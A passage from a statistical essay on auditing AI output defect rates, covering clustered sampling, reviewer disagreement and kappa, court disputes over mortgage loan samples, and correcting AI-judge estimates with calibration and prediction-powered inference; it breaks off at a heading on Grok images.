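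Statisticians measure this with the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of outputs reviewed in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike outputs from the same cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different clusters, and 1 if every cluster is either entirely defective or entirely sound. (Bradley and colleagues used the same letter for something else, the correlation between defectiveness and selection.) Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 1,000 reviews, it is:

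| Outputs per cluster | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 962 | 714 | 333 |
| 20 | 840 | 345 | 95 |
| 100 | 503 | 92 | 20 |

The hospital's acceptance plan required 465 summaries. If reviewers instead read five replies in each of 93 conversations and *ρ* were 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2. The effective sample size would then be only 211, making the test much weaker than the one the hospital agreed to.

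Clustering was a major issue for the broadest sample in the mortgage cases. In Pfaelzer (2013), *Allstate Insurance v. Countrywide Financial Corp*, investors wanted to show that Countrywide had abandoned its underwriting standards across all its securitisations from 2005 to 2007. Cowan proposed to randomly choose 20 securitisations that the investors had not bought, then 52 loans from each, for a total of 1,040. If those loans had been independent, the margin would have been about 3 points. With a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 11.2, the effective sample size is 93 and the margin is about 10 points. Cowan estimated a maximum margin of 10 points, so he may well have allowed for substantial clustering.

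He also planned to combine the 1,040 loans with 9,052 from the securitisations that the investors had bought. These 9,052 loans would have made up 90% of the sample, so without weights the result would have mostly described the pools already in dispute. Pfaelzer admitted the 100-loan samples for individual pools but excluded the broad study because she found its method unreliable.

The simplest way to avoid the design effect is to draw individual outputs at random from the whole population. The ordinary formula is then valid for that population, even if outputs within a conversation are very similar. Clustering still matters for forecasts: if one customer's template produced most of October's defects, November's rate will depend heavily on whether that customer fixes the template.

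Choosing conversations at random and reading one reply from each also avoids the design effect, but it gives replies in longer conversations a lower chance of selection. Once the auditor has chosen a conversation, each reply in it has a one in two chance of selection if there are two replies and a one in 50 chance if there are 50. Suppose half of all conversations have two replies each, with 1% of those replies defective, and half have 50 each, with 5% defective. The unweighted estimate would be 3%, but the true rate is about 4.8%. The auditor can correct this by weighting each reply by the number of replies in its conversation.

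Reading more than one reply per conversation can still be worthwhile if getting started takes most of the time. Let *a* be the time needed to understand a conversation and *b* the extra time to judge each reply. The most efficient number of replies to read is about:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If understanding a conversation takes ten minutes, each reply takes another minute, and *ρ* is 0.2, the auditor should read about six replies per conversation. The design effect is then 2, so six replies give as much precision as three independent ones and take 16 minutes. Reading three replies in separate conversations would take 33 minutes.

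## Defining a defect and handling reviewers who disagree

Careful reviewers often disagree about which outputs are defective. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 outputs. Each flags 20 as defective, but only 10 outputs are on both lists. The defect rate is 1% if both reviewers must flag an output for it to count, and 3% if one flag is enough. The gap between those two rates always equals the share of outputs on which the reviewers disagree, which here is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

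The reviewers agree on the other 98%, but someone who cleared all 1,000 outputs without reading them would also agree with either reviewer 98% of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer placed the same number of flags at random. Two reviewers who each flag 2% of outputs at random would both flag an output 0.04% of the time and both clear it 96.04% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the person who cleared everything unread would score.

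When defects are rare, chance agreement is already so high that a few disagreements use up much of the remaining room. If the two reviewers had each flagged 500 outputs and still disagreed on only 20, kappa would have been 0.96. It also falls with the defect rate when the reviewers' skill stays the same. Take two reviewers who each catch 90% of defects and wrongly flag 1% of sound outputs, making their mistakes independently:

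| True defect rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.07 |

The low kappa values are a useful warning, although some people treat them as a flaw in the statistic. At a true defect rate of 0.1%, about 11 of every 12 flags from these reviewers would be false alarms. A fixed pass mark for kappa, such as 0.6, doesn't work across audits with very different defect rates. An auditor should publish the four counts (here 10 outputs flagged by both, 10 by each reviewer alone and 970 by neither) so that readers can calculate any agreement statistic from them.

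### Two experts and 723 loan files

The Federal Housing Finance Agency's case against Nomura and RBS went to trial in March 2015, after the judge rejected Nomura's reliance on its own pre-purchase review. The main question was whether lenders had made the loans "generally in accordance" with their underwriting guidelines, as the sale documents stated. In *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc*, Cote (2015) detailed how two experts read the same files and reached very different defect rates.

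The sample contained 796 loans from seven pools, including replacements for missing files. The agency's expert, Robert Hunter, had enough documents to re-underwrite 723. He compared each file with the lender's guidelines and looked for strengths that might excuse a departure from them, such as a large deposit. He found at least one departure in 87% of the loans. He judged that the departures in 482 loans, or two thirds, had substantially increased the risk of default, and called those loans materially defective.

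For 37 loans the lender's guidelines were unavailable, and for others they had gaps. Hunter filled in what was missing with 59 minimum standards, drawn from the many guidelines he had examined and his own experience. One limited a borrower's debt payments to 55% of income. The defendants objected that the sale documents had never promised compliance with an industry standard. In a January 2015 ruling, Cote agreed, but she allowed the minimum standards as evidence of what a lender's missing guidelines had probably required.

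The defendants' expert, Michael Forester, put the number of loans with substantial defects at 40 at most, or 5.5%. His teams looked for reasons to reject Hunter's findings instead of re-underwriting the sample. He dismissed every finding that rested on a minimum standard. He ignored documents from outside the loan file, even when they showed that the borrower had lied. If a file contained a warning sign, he presumed that the lender had investigated it and that the record of the investigation had since gone missing.

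If we treat the two experts as reviewers and assume that Forester's 40 loans were all among Hunter's 482, they would have agreed on only 39% of the loans, with a kappa of about 0.06.

The defendants wanted Cote to reject Hunter's work entirely. She said that if she had to choose between the experts she would choose Hunter, but she didn't think she had to. She reviewed the reports on the 482 loans one by one, weighing each finding against Forester's answer. She disregarded some types of finding, including those based on missing documents, since nobody could tell whether a document had never existed or had been lost in the intervening decade. She confirmed material defects in 362 of the 723 loans, or 50%. Rates in individual pools ranged from 45% to 59%.

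Because she reread only the loans Hunter had flagged, her review could lower his figure but not raise it. That was reasonable in a trial, where the agency had to prove its case, but it would bias an audit meant to estimate the rate.

Cote thought the loans with missing or inadequate files were more likely than not to have significant defects. The agency's statistician had assumed these files were missing at random, but she accepted his calculation as cautious. The assumption mattered mainly in the pool where 53 of the first 100 files were missing. Cote found that 47% of the loans with usable files in that pool were defective, but the defect rate among all the loans drawn for it could have been anywhere from 31% to 64%.

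The defendants appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld an award of about $806 million in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc.* (2017). The court held that a judge deciding the facts may accept part of an expert's analysis, and that the criticisms of Hunter weakened the analysis only marginally. Cote had also found false statements about credit ratings and about the loans' size relative to the homes' value. The appeals court didn't review those findings because the false statement about underwriting was enough to decide the case.

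### Why the experts were 61 points apart

Sampling error for 723 loans is at most about 4 percentage points. The experts' rates differed by 61 points, and most of that came from choices about what to count.

Hunter asked whether a loan had met the guidelines, while Forester instead asked whether a reasonable underwriter "could have found" that it did. The defendants had a fair point that underwriting involves judgement, since some guidelines told lenders to use common sense. Hunter admitted to being a little stricter than he imagined the lenders had been. But the defendants chose not to have the whole sample re-underwritten under a more flexible reading.

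Hunter counted only loans with material defects, which gave a rate of 67%. Including loans with merely technical defects would have raised it to 87%. Cote also had to decide how many defective loans would make the statement about a whole pool materially false, and took 5% as the threshold because the sale documents treated a difference of that size as important. Even Forester's figure exceeded it. The Second Circuit accepted 5% as a starting point, provided the judge also considered how much the misstatement would matter to a reasonable investor. An AI audit also needs to define how serious a fault makes one output defective and how many defective outputs breach the contract or contradict the company's claim.

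The minimum standards caused a long argument but had little effect on the defect rate. They accounted for the defects in 44 of the 362 loans, and without those loans the rate would still have been 44%. The principle still matters, though. If a company tightens its rules in December and an auditor applies them to October's outputs, the auditor is measuring how many would fail today rather than how many broke the rules in force at the time.

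Hindsight affected more loans. The defendants counted 289 for which Hunter had used documents created after the loan was made. A bankruptcy filing from 2014, for instance, might show that a borrower had never lived in the home. Cote allowed such evidence because the question was whether the statements about the loans were true. If the defendants had still been able to argue that they took reasonable care, it would have mattered what anyone could have known at the time. Similarly, a medical summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in the patient's record is defective if the standard is the truth about the patient, but not if the standard is fidelity to the record.

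A standard also has to say how several small faults add up. Forester considered Hunter's findings one at a time and didn't assess each loan as a whole. The agency's property expert, John Kilpatrick, had a better method for the appraisals. He asked 31 factual questions about each one, assigned points to each failure by seriousness, and set a threshold of 20 points. Of 205 appraisals his software had flagged as inflated, 184 failed. Cote then removed the points for every answer the defendants' expert had criticised, and only 9 of the 184 fell below the threshold. A scored checklist lets an adjudicator see quickly whether a dispute over one answer changes the verdict.

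Each expert also appeared for one side, and reviewers can feel pressure from the people who hire them. In a 2003 survey that Cote mentioned, 55% of property appraisers said they had felt uncomfortable pressure to overstate values in more than half of their appraisals. Fees can also affect quality. Clayton reviewed loans for Nomura before Nomura bought them. It worried about the work's profitability and gave its reviewers short summaries of the lenders' guidelines to speed them up. In an AI audit, reviewers should earn the same whatever they find and have enough paid time to read each output properly. Ideally, they shouldn't know which side hired them.

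### Clinicians and journalists

Reviewers of AI outputs have to make even less settled judgements. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described a review of more than 1,800 replies to people showing signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each reply was desirable, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

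If two clinicians read the same replies, the rate of undesirable replies would be 23 to 29 percentage points higher when one objection is enough than when both must object. The agreement figures alone don't show how much better than chance the clinicians did, which is what kappa measures. Agreement of 74% would give a kappa of 0.48 if each clinician found half the replies undesirable, but about zero if each found only 15% undesirable.

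The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Disagreement between reviewers affects a comparison like this less than it affects a single defect rate, since a harsh reviewer is likely to be harsh on both models. The result isn't a defect rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations and warned that error rates on its tests do not represent average traffic. For real traffic, it estimated that undesirable replies had fallen by 65% to 80%, but it didn't give the starting rate. OpenAI also expects to keep refining its definitions, so later figures may not be comparable. An auditor who changes a definition can keep results comparable by having reviewers judge some of the old outputs again under the new definition.

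The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a larger review of answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Broadcasters in 18 countries, 22 in all, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A total of 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. An issue was "significant" if it would materially affect the aspect being rated. For accuracy, that meant it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

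The headline rate was 45%, the share of answers with at least one significant issue. For the same answers, judged by the same journalists, the rate would be 81% if minor issues also counted and 20% if only significant inaccuracies counted.

Teams at each broadcaster then checked every significant issue to see whether the evidence supported it and whether the journalist had classified it correctly. They compared similar cases and consulted the original reviewer where necessary, and a central team made a further check. They also checked that journalists had logged sourcing problems correctly. Like Cote's review of the 482 loans, this process is much better at removing false alarms than at finding problems that the first reader missed. The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in the result, many of which try to block AI assistants from using their content. Hiding the assistants'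 names prevented favouritism among the four but not harshness towards all of them.

The 45% doesn't estimate how often people get a bad answer, because the organisers favoured stories that most of the broadcasters had covered, and each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The set is still more natural than OpenAI's, since the organisers chose questions that audiences had searched for and didn't try to trick the assistants. Leaving sourcing aside, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 9% on how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, so a different 30 questions could easily have produced a different overall figure.

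The four assistants also counted equally, although people use some more than others. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers and ChatGPT in 36%. If ChatGPT received 70% of questions and the others 10% each, the weighted rate would be about 40%.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two reviewers applied safety labels to pairs of prompts and replies and agreed on 92.57% of them, with a kappa of 0.664. But one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other only 103. The published statistics fit a total of 1,050 pairs, which would mean that both reviewers flagged 93, the first alone flagged 68 and the second alone flagged 10. The harmful share would then be 8.9% if both had to flag a pair and 16.3% if one flag was enough.

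The study also shows why a standard should specify what reviewers are judging. Labels based on the prompt alone matched the first reviewer's verdict on the whole exchange only 61% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the model had replied safely to a malicious request. An audit that counted malicious requests as defects would count those safe replies against the model.

### Writing the standard and checking the reviewers

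A written standard should sort defects by severity, with examples on either side of each boundary. For the hospital's medical summaries, it might use three grades:

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could seriously harm the patient if a doctor relied on it | A drug dose ten times too high |
| Major | Could change a doctor's decision | A recent abnormal test result left out |
| Minor | Would not mislead a doctor | A misspelled ward name |

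The standard should also say which documents reviewers may consult, what date they should judge by, and what to do when they can't tell. More grades are not necessarily better. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis showing that the number of categories and the intensity of training both affect how well reviewers agree. The auditor should test the standard on outputs from outside the sample, fix whatever confuses people, and then keep it unchanged. If it must change during the review, reviewers must recheck the outputs they have already judged.

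A second person should then review some of the outputs without seeing the first person's labels. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 chatbot replies and another independently labelled 100 of them. The category they agreed on least had a kappa of 0.54, and the researchers concluded that the distinction itself was hard to draw.

When defects are rare, a random part of the sample contains too few of them to be much use, so it is better for the second reviewer to read every flagged output and a random selection of the cleared ones, mixed together. Suppose the first reviewer reads 5,000 outputs and flags 100. The second reads those 100 and a tenth of the other 4,900, confirms 70 of the flags, and flags 3 outputs that the first had cleared. Each of those 3 represents 10 cleared outputs, so an estimated 130 outputs (2.6%) would be flagged by at least one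 reviewer and 70 (1.4%) by both. The 2.6% is uncertain because it depends on those 3 outputs. The exact interval for that count is about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the rate between 2.1% and 3.8%.

When two reviewers have read every output, a third person can adjudicate their disagreements. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three but takes far less time. Suppose 1% of outputs are defective, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of defects and wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs. One reviewer alone would report a rate of about 1.8%, because more than half the flags would be false alarms. With adjudication, the reported rate would be 0.93%, and the adjudicator would read only about 23 outputs per 1,000. The adjudicator shouldn't know who gave which label, and should also read some outputs on which the first two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The auditor should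 keep all the original labels.

Auditors can detect mistakes that reviewers share by using seeded cases, which are outputs whose correct label is already well established. The auditor mixes them in without telling the reviewers and leaves them out of the final rate. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 seeded defects has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%. The seeded defects have to be as subtle as real ones, or the estimate will be too high. The auditor also needs plenty of seeded cases that are sound, because a reviewer with no false alarms in 300 could still be wrongly flagging up to 1% of sound outputs, which is ten times a true defect rate of 0.1%.

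### Estimating error without an answer key

Often nobody knows the right answers, even for a few outputs. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate reviewers' error rates from their labels alone, with clinicians' assessments of patients as their example. Let *p* be the true defect rate, and let *s*ⱼ and *c*ⱼ be reviewer *j*'s sensitivity and specificity. Write *x*ⱼ = 1 if the reviewer flags an output and 0 if not. The probability of any pattern of labels is:

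$$P(x) = p\prod_j s_j^{x_j}(1-s_j)^{1-x_j} + (1-p)\prod_j (1-c_j)^{x_j}c_j^{1-x_j}$$

The first term covers the case where the output is defective, and the second covers the case where it is sound. A computer starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. It then uses those estimates to calculate the probability that each output is defective, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

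With three reviewers like those in the adjudication example, an output that only one of them flags has about a 3% chance of being defective, while one that two of them flag has a 93% chance. If one reviewer were much more accurate than the others, the method would give that person's label more weight, which a majority vote can't do.

Two reviewers are not enough to estimate the model's unknowns, because their labels provide only three independent frequencies and there are five unknowns: the defect rate and two error rates for each reviewer. In the opening example, the counts of 10, 10, 10 and 970 fit a true defect rate of 4% if neither reviewer ever raises a false alarm and each misses half the defects, but they also fit a rate of about 1% if neither ever misses a defect. The true rate can therefore be higher than the 3% of outputs that at least one reviewer flagged. Three reviewers provide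 seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough.

The weakness of this simple version is that it assumes reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three misread the same instruction, they will agree, and the calculation will count their shared mistake as accuracy. Estimates of sensitivity are also unreliable when the sample contains only a few defects. Seeded cases help with both problems, so an auditor should use them even when a Dawid–Skene estimate is available.

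### Mistakes and differences of values

Some disagreements disappear when the auditor shows both reviewers the evidence. If a summary gives a dose of 50 milligrams and the record shows 5, the reviewer who cleared it missed an error. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* examined 91 cases in which most human reviewers disagreed with most AI models about a user's intent, and found that the human reviewers systematically made two kinds of mistake. Better training would probably reduce one of them. Mistakes like these need correcting, and counting them as legitimate differences of opinion would make the defect rate look more debatable than it is.

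Other disagreements remain after reviewers have read the same rule and accepted the same facts. Two psychiatrists may agree on what a chatbot told a distressed user and still disagree about whether it should have urged the person to call a crisis line. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which collected harm ratings for several AI models, found more disagreement about some models' replies than about others' and attributed this to real ambiguity rather than careless reviewing. That explanation is plausible but hard to establish from ratings alone, because reviewers are also more likely to misread ambiguous replies.

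The pattern of disagreement can help explain why reviewers disagree. If two equally careful reviewers differ only because of careless mistakes, each should flag about the same number of outputs that the other passed, as in the opening example, where each reviewer alone flagged 10. In the safety study the split was apparently 68 to 10, which suggests that one reviewer had a lower threshold for harm. The auditor can also have reviewers judge some of the same outputs again a few weeks later. Reviewers who often reverse their own verdicts are probably guessing or inattentive. If they repeat their verdicts, they may have a settled view or may have misunderstood the rule, and the auditor has to ask which.

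A set of labels can still be useful when reviewers disagree over hard cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.55 on prompts chosen from a safety classifier's mistakes. A classifier trained on their combined labels still did slightly better than one trained on the original labels. A kappa from borderline cases like these also understates how well the same reviewers would agree on a more ordinary mix.

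When the remaining disagreement is about values, the auditor should report both a strict rate, which counts an output as defective if any reviewer does, and a lenient rate, which counts it only if all reviewers do. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* uses "stricter" in the opposite sense, for the reviewer who flagged fewer pairs. In the opening example, the strict rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 4.3%, and the lenient rate is 1%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Reviewing more outputs would narrow both intervals but would not close the gap between the rates. If a contract sets a limit of 2%, the company passes only under the lenient reading, so the contract has to specify which reading applies. Adding reviewers tends to raise the strict rate and lower the lenient one, so the contract should also fix the number of reviewers.

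A Dawid–Skene estimate is a poor way to settle disagreements between reviewers who apply different standards, because it assumes that every output has one correct label and will usually treat a consistent minority as inaccurate. Suppose reviewers in one country flag 1% of a chatbot's replies about religion as offensive, and reviewers in another flag 4% of the same replies. The average, 2.5%, reflects neither group's standard. The auditor should publish both rates, and the company or its regulator should decide which standard applies to which users.

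## Using AI judges without inheriting their errors

Because human review is slow, companies often use another AI model to label the outputs, and this AI judge can label all of them. If it labels all 10 million replies a service sent in October and flags 120,000, the flagged rate is exactly 1.2%, with no sampling error. But the judge misses some defects and flags some sound replies, so the flagged rate is a biased estimate of the defect rate.

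Fiedler (2026) observes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it has become common to report a judge's raw results without correcting for this bias or giving a confidence interval.

### From the flagged rate to the defect rate

A judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of defects it flags, and its specificity, *c*, is the share of sound outputs it leaves unflagged. If the true defect rate is *p*, the flagged rate *f* is the sum of the defects it catches and its false alarms:

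$$f = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$p = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose an AI judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.2% of 10 million replies as defective. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate and dividing by 0.89 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) gives a true defect rate of about 0.22%, or roughly 22,000 replies. The judge catches about 20,000 of these and wrongly flags about 100,000 others, so about five in six flags are false.

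The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected defect rate | Defective replies in 10 million | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 99.0% | 0.22% | 22,000 | 83% |
| 99.2% | 0.45% | 45,000 | 66% |
| 99.5% | 0.78% | 78,000 | 41% |
| 99.9% | 1.22% | 122,000 | 8% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99%, changing the sensitivity from 80% to 95% only moves the estimate from 0.25% to 0.21%.

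For this judge, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below about 9%, because false alarms outnumber missed defects, and too low when the true rate is above that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. That judge would overstate the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time, giving a score of 30% to a model that got everything wrong, and would understate the accuracy of any model that is right more than 75% of the time.

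### What the calibration sample has to contain

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance. The auditor estimates them from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so the auditor has to settle disagreements between reviewers first. Lee and colleagues' interval then allows for the uncertainty in the calibration as well as in the flagged rate. In terms of defects, the variance is approximately:

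$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{N} + \frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0}\right]$$

*N* is the number of outputs the judge labelled, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of defective and sound outputs in the calibration sample. Running the judge on more outputs reduces only the first term. When defects are rare, *p*² is tiny, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the last term, which depends on the sound outputs.

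If the judge flags 10 of 1,000 outputs that people have confirmed as sound, its estimated specificity is 99%, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The true defect rate in October could therefore be between zero and about 0.8%. With 100 false alarms in 10,000 sound outputs, the range is still zero to 0.43%.

The formula gives a negative defect rate when the calibration sample's false-alarm rate is higher than the share of the whole population that the judge flags, for example 1.5% compared with 1.2%. Auditors normally report zero in that case, but they should also investigate. The discrepancy may be due to chance, or the calibration outputs may be unlike the ones being audited.

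When the number of human labels is fixed, Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, perhaps ten sound and ten defective outputs, and using it to decide how many more of each to label. For the judge in the example, the best mix is about 150 sound outputs for every defective one. A pilot with ten sound outputs would be much too small here because it would probably contain no false alarms.

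Estimating October's rate to within a relative margin of 25% would take about 150,000 sound calibration outputs. People reviewing a random sample without the judge would need only about 27,000 outputs. Calibrating the judge would take fewer labels than that only if its specificity were above roughly 99.8%.

Reusing the calibration could still make it worthwhile. An auditor who used the same 150,000 labels for twelve monthly audits would need fewer labels per audit than one who recalibrated each time. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the defect rate changes between the calibration and the audit, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With defects this rare, a drop in specificity from 99% to 98.8% would create thousands of apparent defects.

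### Judging everything and correcting by the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the judge's errors without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels every output, and people label a random sample of them. The auditor subtracts the judge's defect rate in that sample from the human defect rate, then adds the difference to the judge's overall rate.

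For example, suppose an AI judge flags 34% of 100,000 answers about the news as defective. People review a random 1,000 of them and find 290 defects. The judge missed 30 of these and flagged 70 sound answers, for a total of 330 flags. In this sample, the defect rate is 29% according to people and 33% according to the judge, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 34% minus 4 percentage points, or 30%. The margin of error is about 2.0 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 29% with a margin of 2.8 points, and reducing that margin to 2.0 would have taken about twice as many labels.

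The interval is valid in large samples however inaccurate the judge is, because the human labels measure the judge's average error in the population being audited. But the labelled outputs must be a random sample of that population, and the auditor must not use them to tune the judge.

A valid interval can still be wide. The basic method gives a narrower interval than human labels alone only if the differences between human and AI labels vary less than the human labels do. In the October example, the judge and an accurate reviewer would disagree on 1% of the replies, while only 0.22% are defective, so the correction would make the margin more than twice as wide as it would be without the judge.

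A later version, PPI++, reduces this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

$$\hat p = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on everything} - \text{judge's rate on the labelled part})$$

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. For the news answers, a judge that correctly labels 90% of defective answers and 90% of sound ones reduces the number by about 60%. For October's replies, the best weight is about 0.17 and the reduction is only 15%, which leaves 23,000 outputs for people to read.

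The auditor also has to estimate the best weight from the labelled sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that with a limited number of labels, PPI++ can be less accurate than human labels alone. It is more accurate only if the correlation is above a threshold that depends on the sample size. For data that follow a bell curve, the threshold is 1/√(*n* − 2), or 0.1 for about 100 labels. Labels of rare defects are far from a bell curve. A thousand of October's replies would contain only about two defects, too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

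When defects are this rare, the judge is more useful for choosing what people read, as in the stratified samples described earlier. With the best split between flagged and unflagged replies, people would need to review about 4,600 replies instead of 27,000, according to the formula. However, the unflagged replies they review would contain less than one missed defect on average, so a cautious auditor would read more of them.

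### Eight models marking one another's answers

In October 2026, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues) compared direct auditing with judge-assisted auditing on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Because the answers were already known, the researchers could reveal some of them to simulate human checks of those outputs, then compare each estimate with the true accuracy.

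For the judge-assisted audits, eight models each marked the answers of the other seven, making 56 judge-model pairs on each benchmark. The researchers compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate each judge and correct its verdicts with the number needed for a simple random audit of the same precision. Using a judge required fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 MMLU-Pro pairs and in none of the MMMU-Pro pairs.

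The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 89% of Llama's answers and reduced the number of human labels needed by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time while detecting no mistakes.

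Even the six successful pairs didn't always save money, because running a judge also costs money. At October 2026 prices, GPT-5.5 judging Llama was cheaper than a direct audit if a human label cost more than about 9 cents. For the other five pairs, the break-even price of a human label ranged from $0.34 to $21.55. At $2 per label, four of the six pairs would save money.

AI also helped with direct auditing. The researchers divided GPT-5.5's answers into strata by the model's stated confidence and sampled each stratum in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking the same number of answers from each stratum raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence strata.

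The comparison favored the judges. It counted human labels as if the judge's verdicts were unlimited and free, assumed the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for calibration, and left out the work of finding that mix. But it covered only the correction for sensitivity and specificity, and PPI++ can do much better with the same judge. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones, and 70% of its verdicts were correct, which implies that about 41% of the answers it graded were right. At that rate, the correction needs about four times as many human labels as a direct audit, while PPI++ with plenty of labels should need about 20% fewer than a direct audit.

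The questions were also multiple-choice, each with a definite correct answer. In an audit of open-ended replies, both the judge and the human reviewers would probably make more mistakes.

### When the calibration no longer fits

Reusing a calibration is most dangerous when comparing two models. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by *J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The correction divides by *J*, so a weak judge magnifies any error in the calibration.

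Fiedler had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, mark answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Mistral's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, which was too low to distinguish from guessing. In one comparison, a calibration shared between the two smaller models gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. In Fiedler's simulations, sharing a calibration could give a worse estimate than the uncorrected verdicts. He recommends measuring *J* separately for each audited model and reporting the values with their intervals, although this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

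A judge may also be related to the model it audits. If both learned the same false fact, the judge will accept the mistake. If a judge catches 90% of other models' defects but only 45% of a related model's, calibrating it on the other models would turn a true defect rate of 4% into an estimate of 2%. Judges can also do poorly for reasons other than being related. Gemma 4 was much worse at marking Gemma 3's biology answers than Qwen's, with a *J* of 0.18 compared with 0.53, but the unrelated Mistral judge had nearly as large a gap, so something about Gemma 3's answers apparently made them hard for both judges. An auditor should prefer an unrelated judge, but should still calibrate it on the audited model's outputs.

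Companies also update the models they use as judges, sometimes halfway through an audit. If an update lowered the October judge's specificity from 99% to 98.5%, the flagged rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.7%. The defect rate corrected with the old calibration would more than triple, from 0.22% to 0.78%, although the service hadn't changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) is about telling a change in the judge from a change in the system.

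An update to an AI judge can change its error rate. For example, an update could raise the number of false alarms on 10,000 sound outputs from about 100 to 150. The auditor can guard against this by fixing the judge's version and instructions, and by regularly rerunning the judge on a stored set of human-labelled outputs. Because the stored outputs stay the same, any rise in false alarms on them must come from the judge. The auditor would then calibrate the new version and analyse its verdicts separately.

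### Three million Grok images

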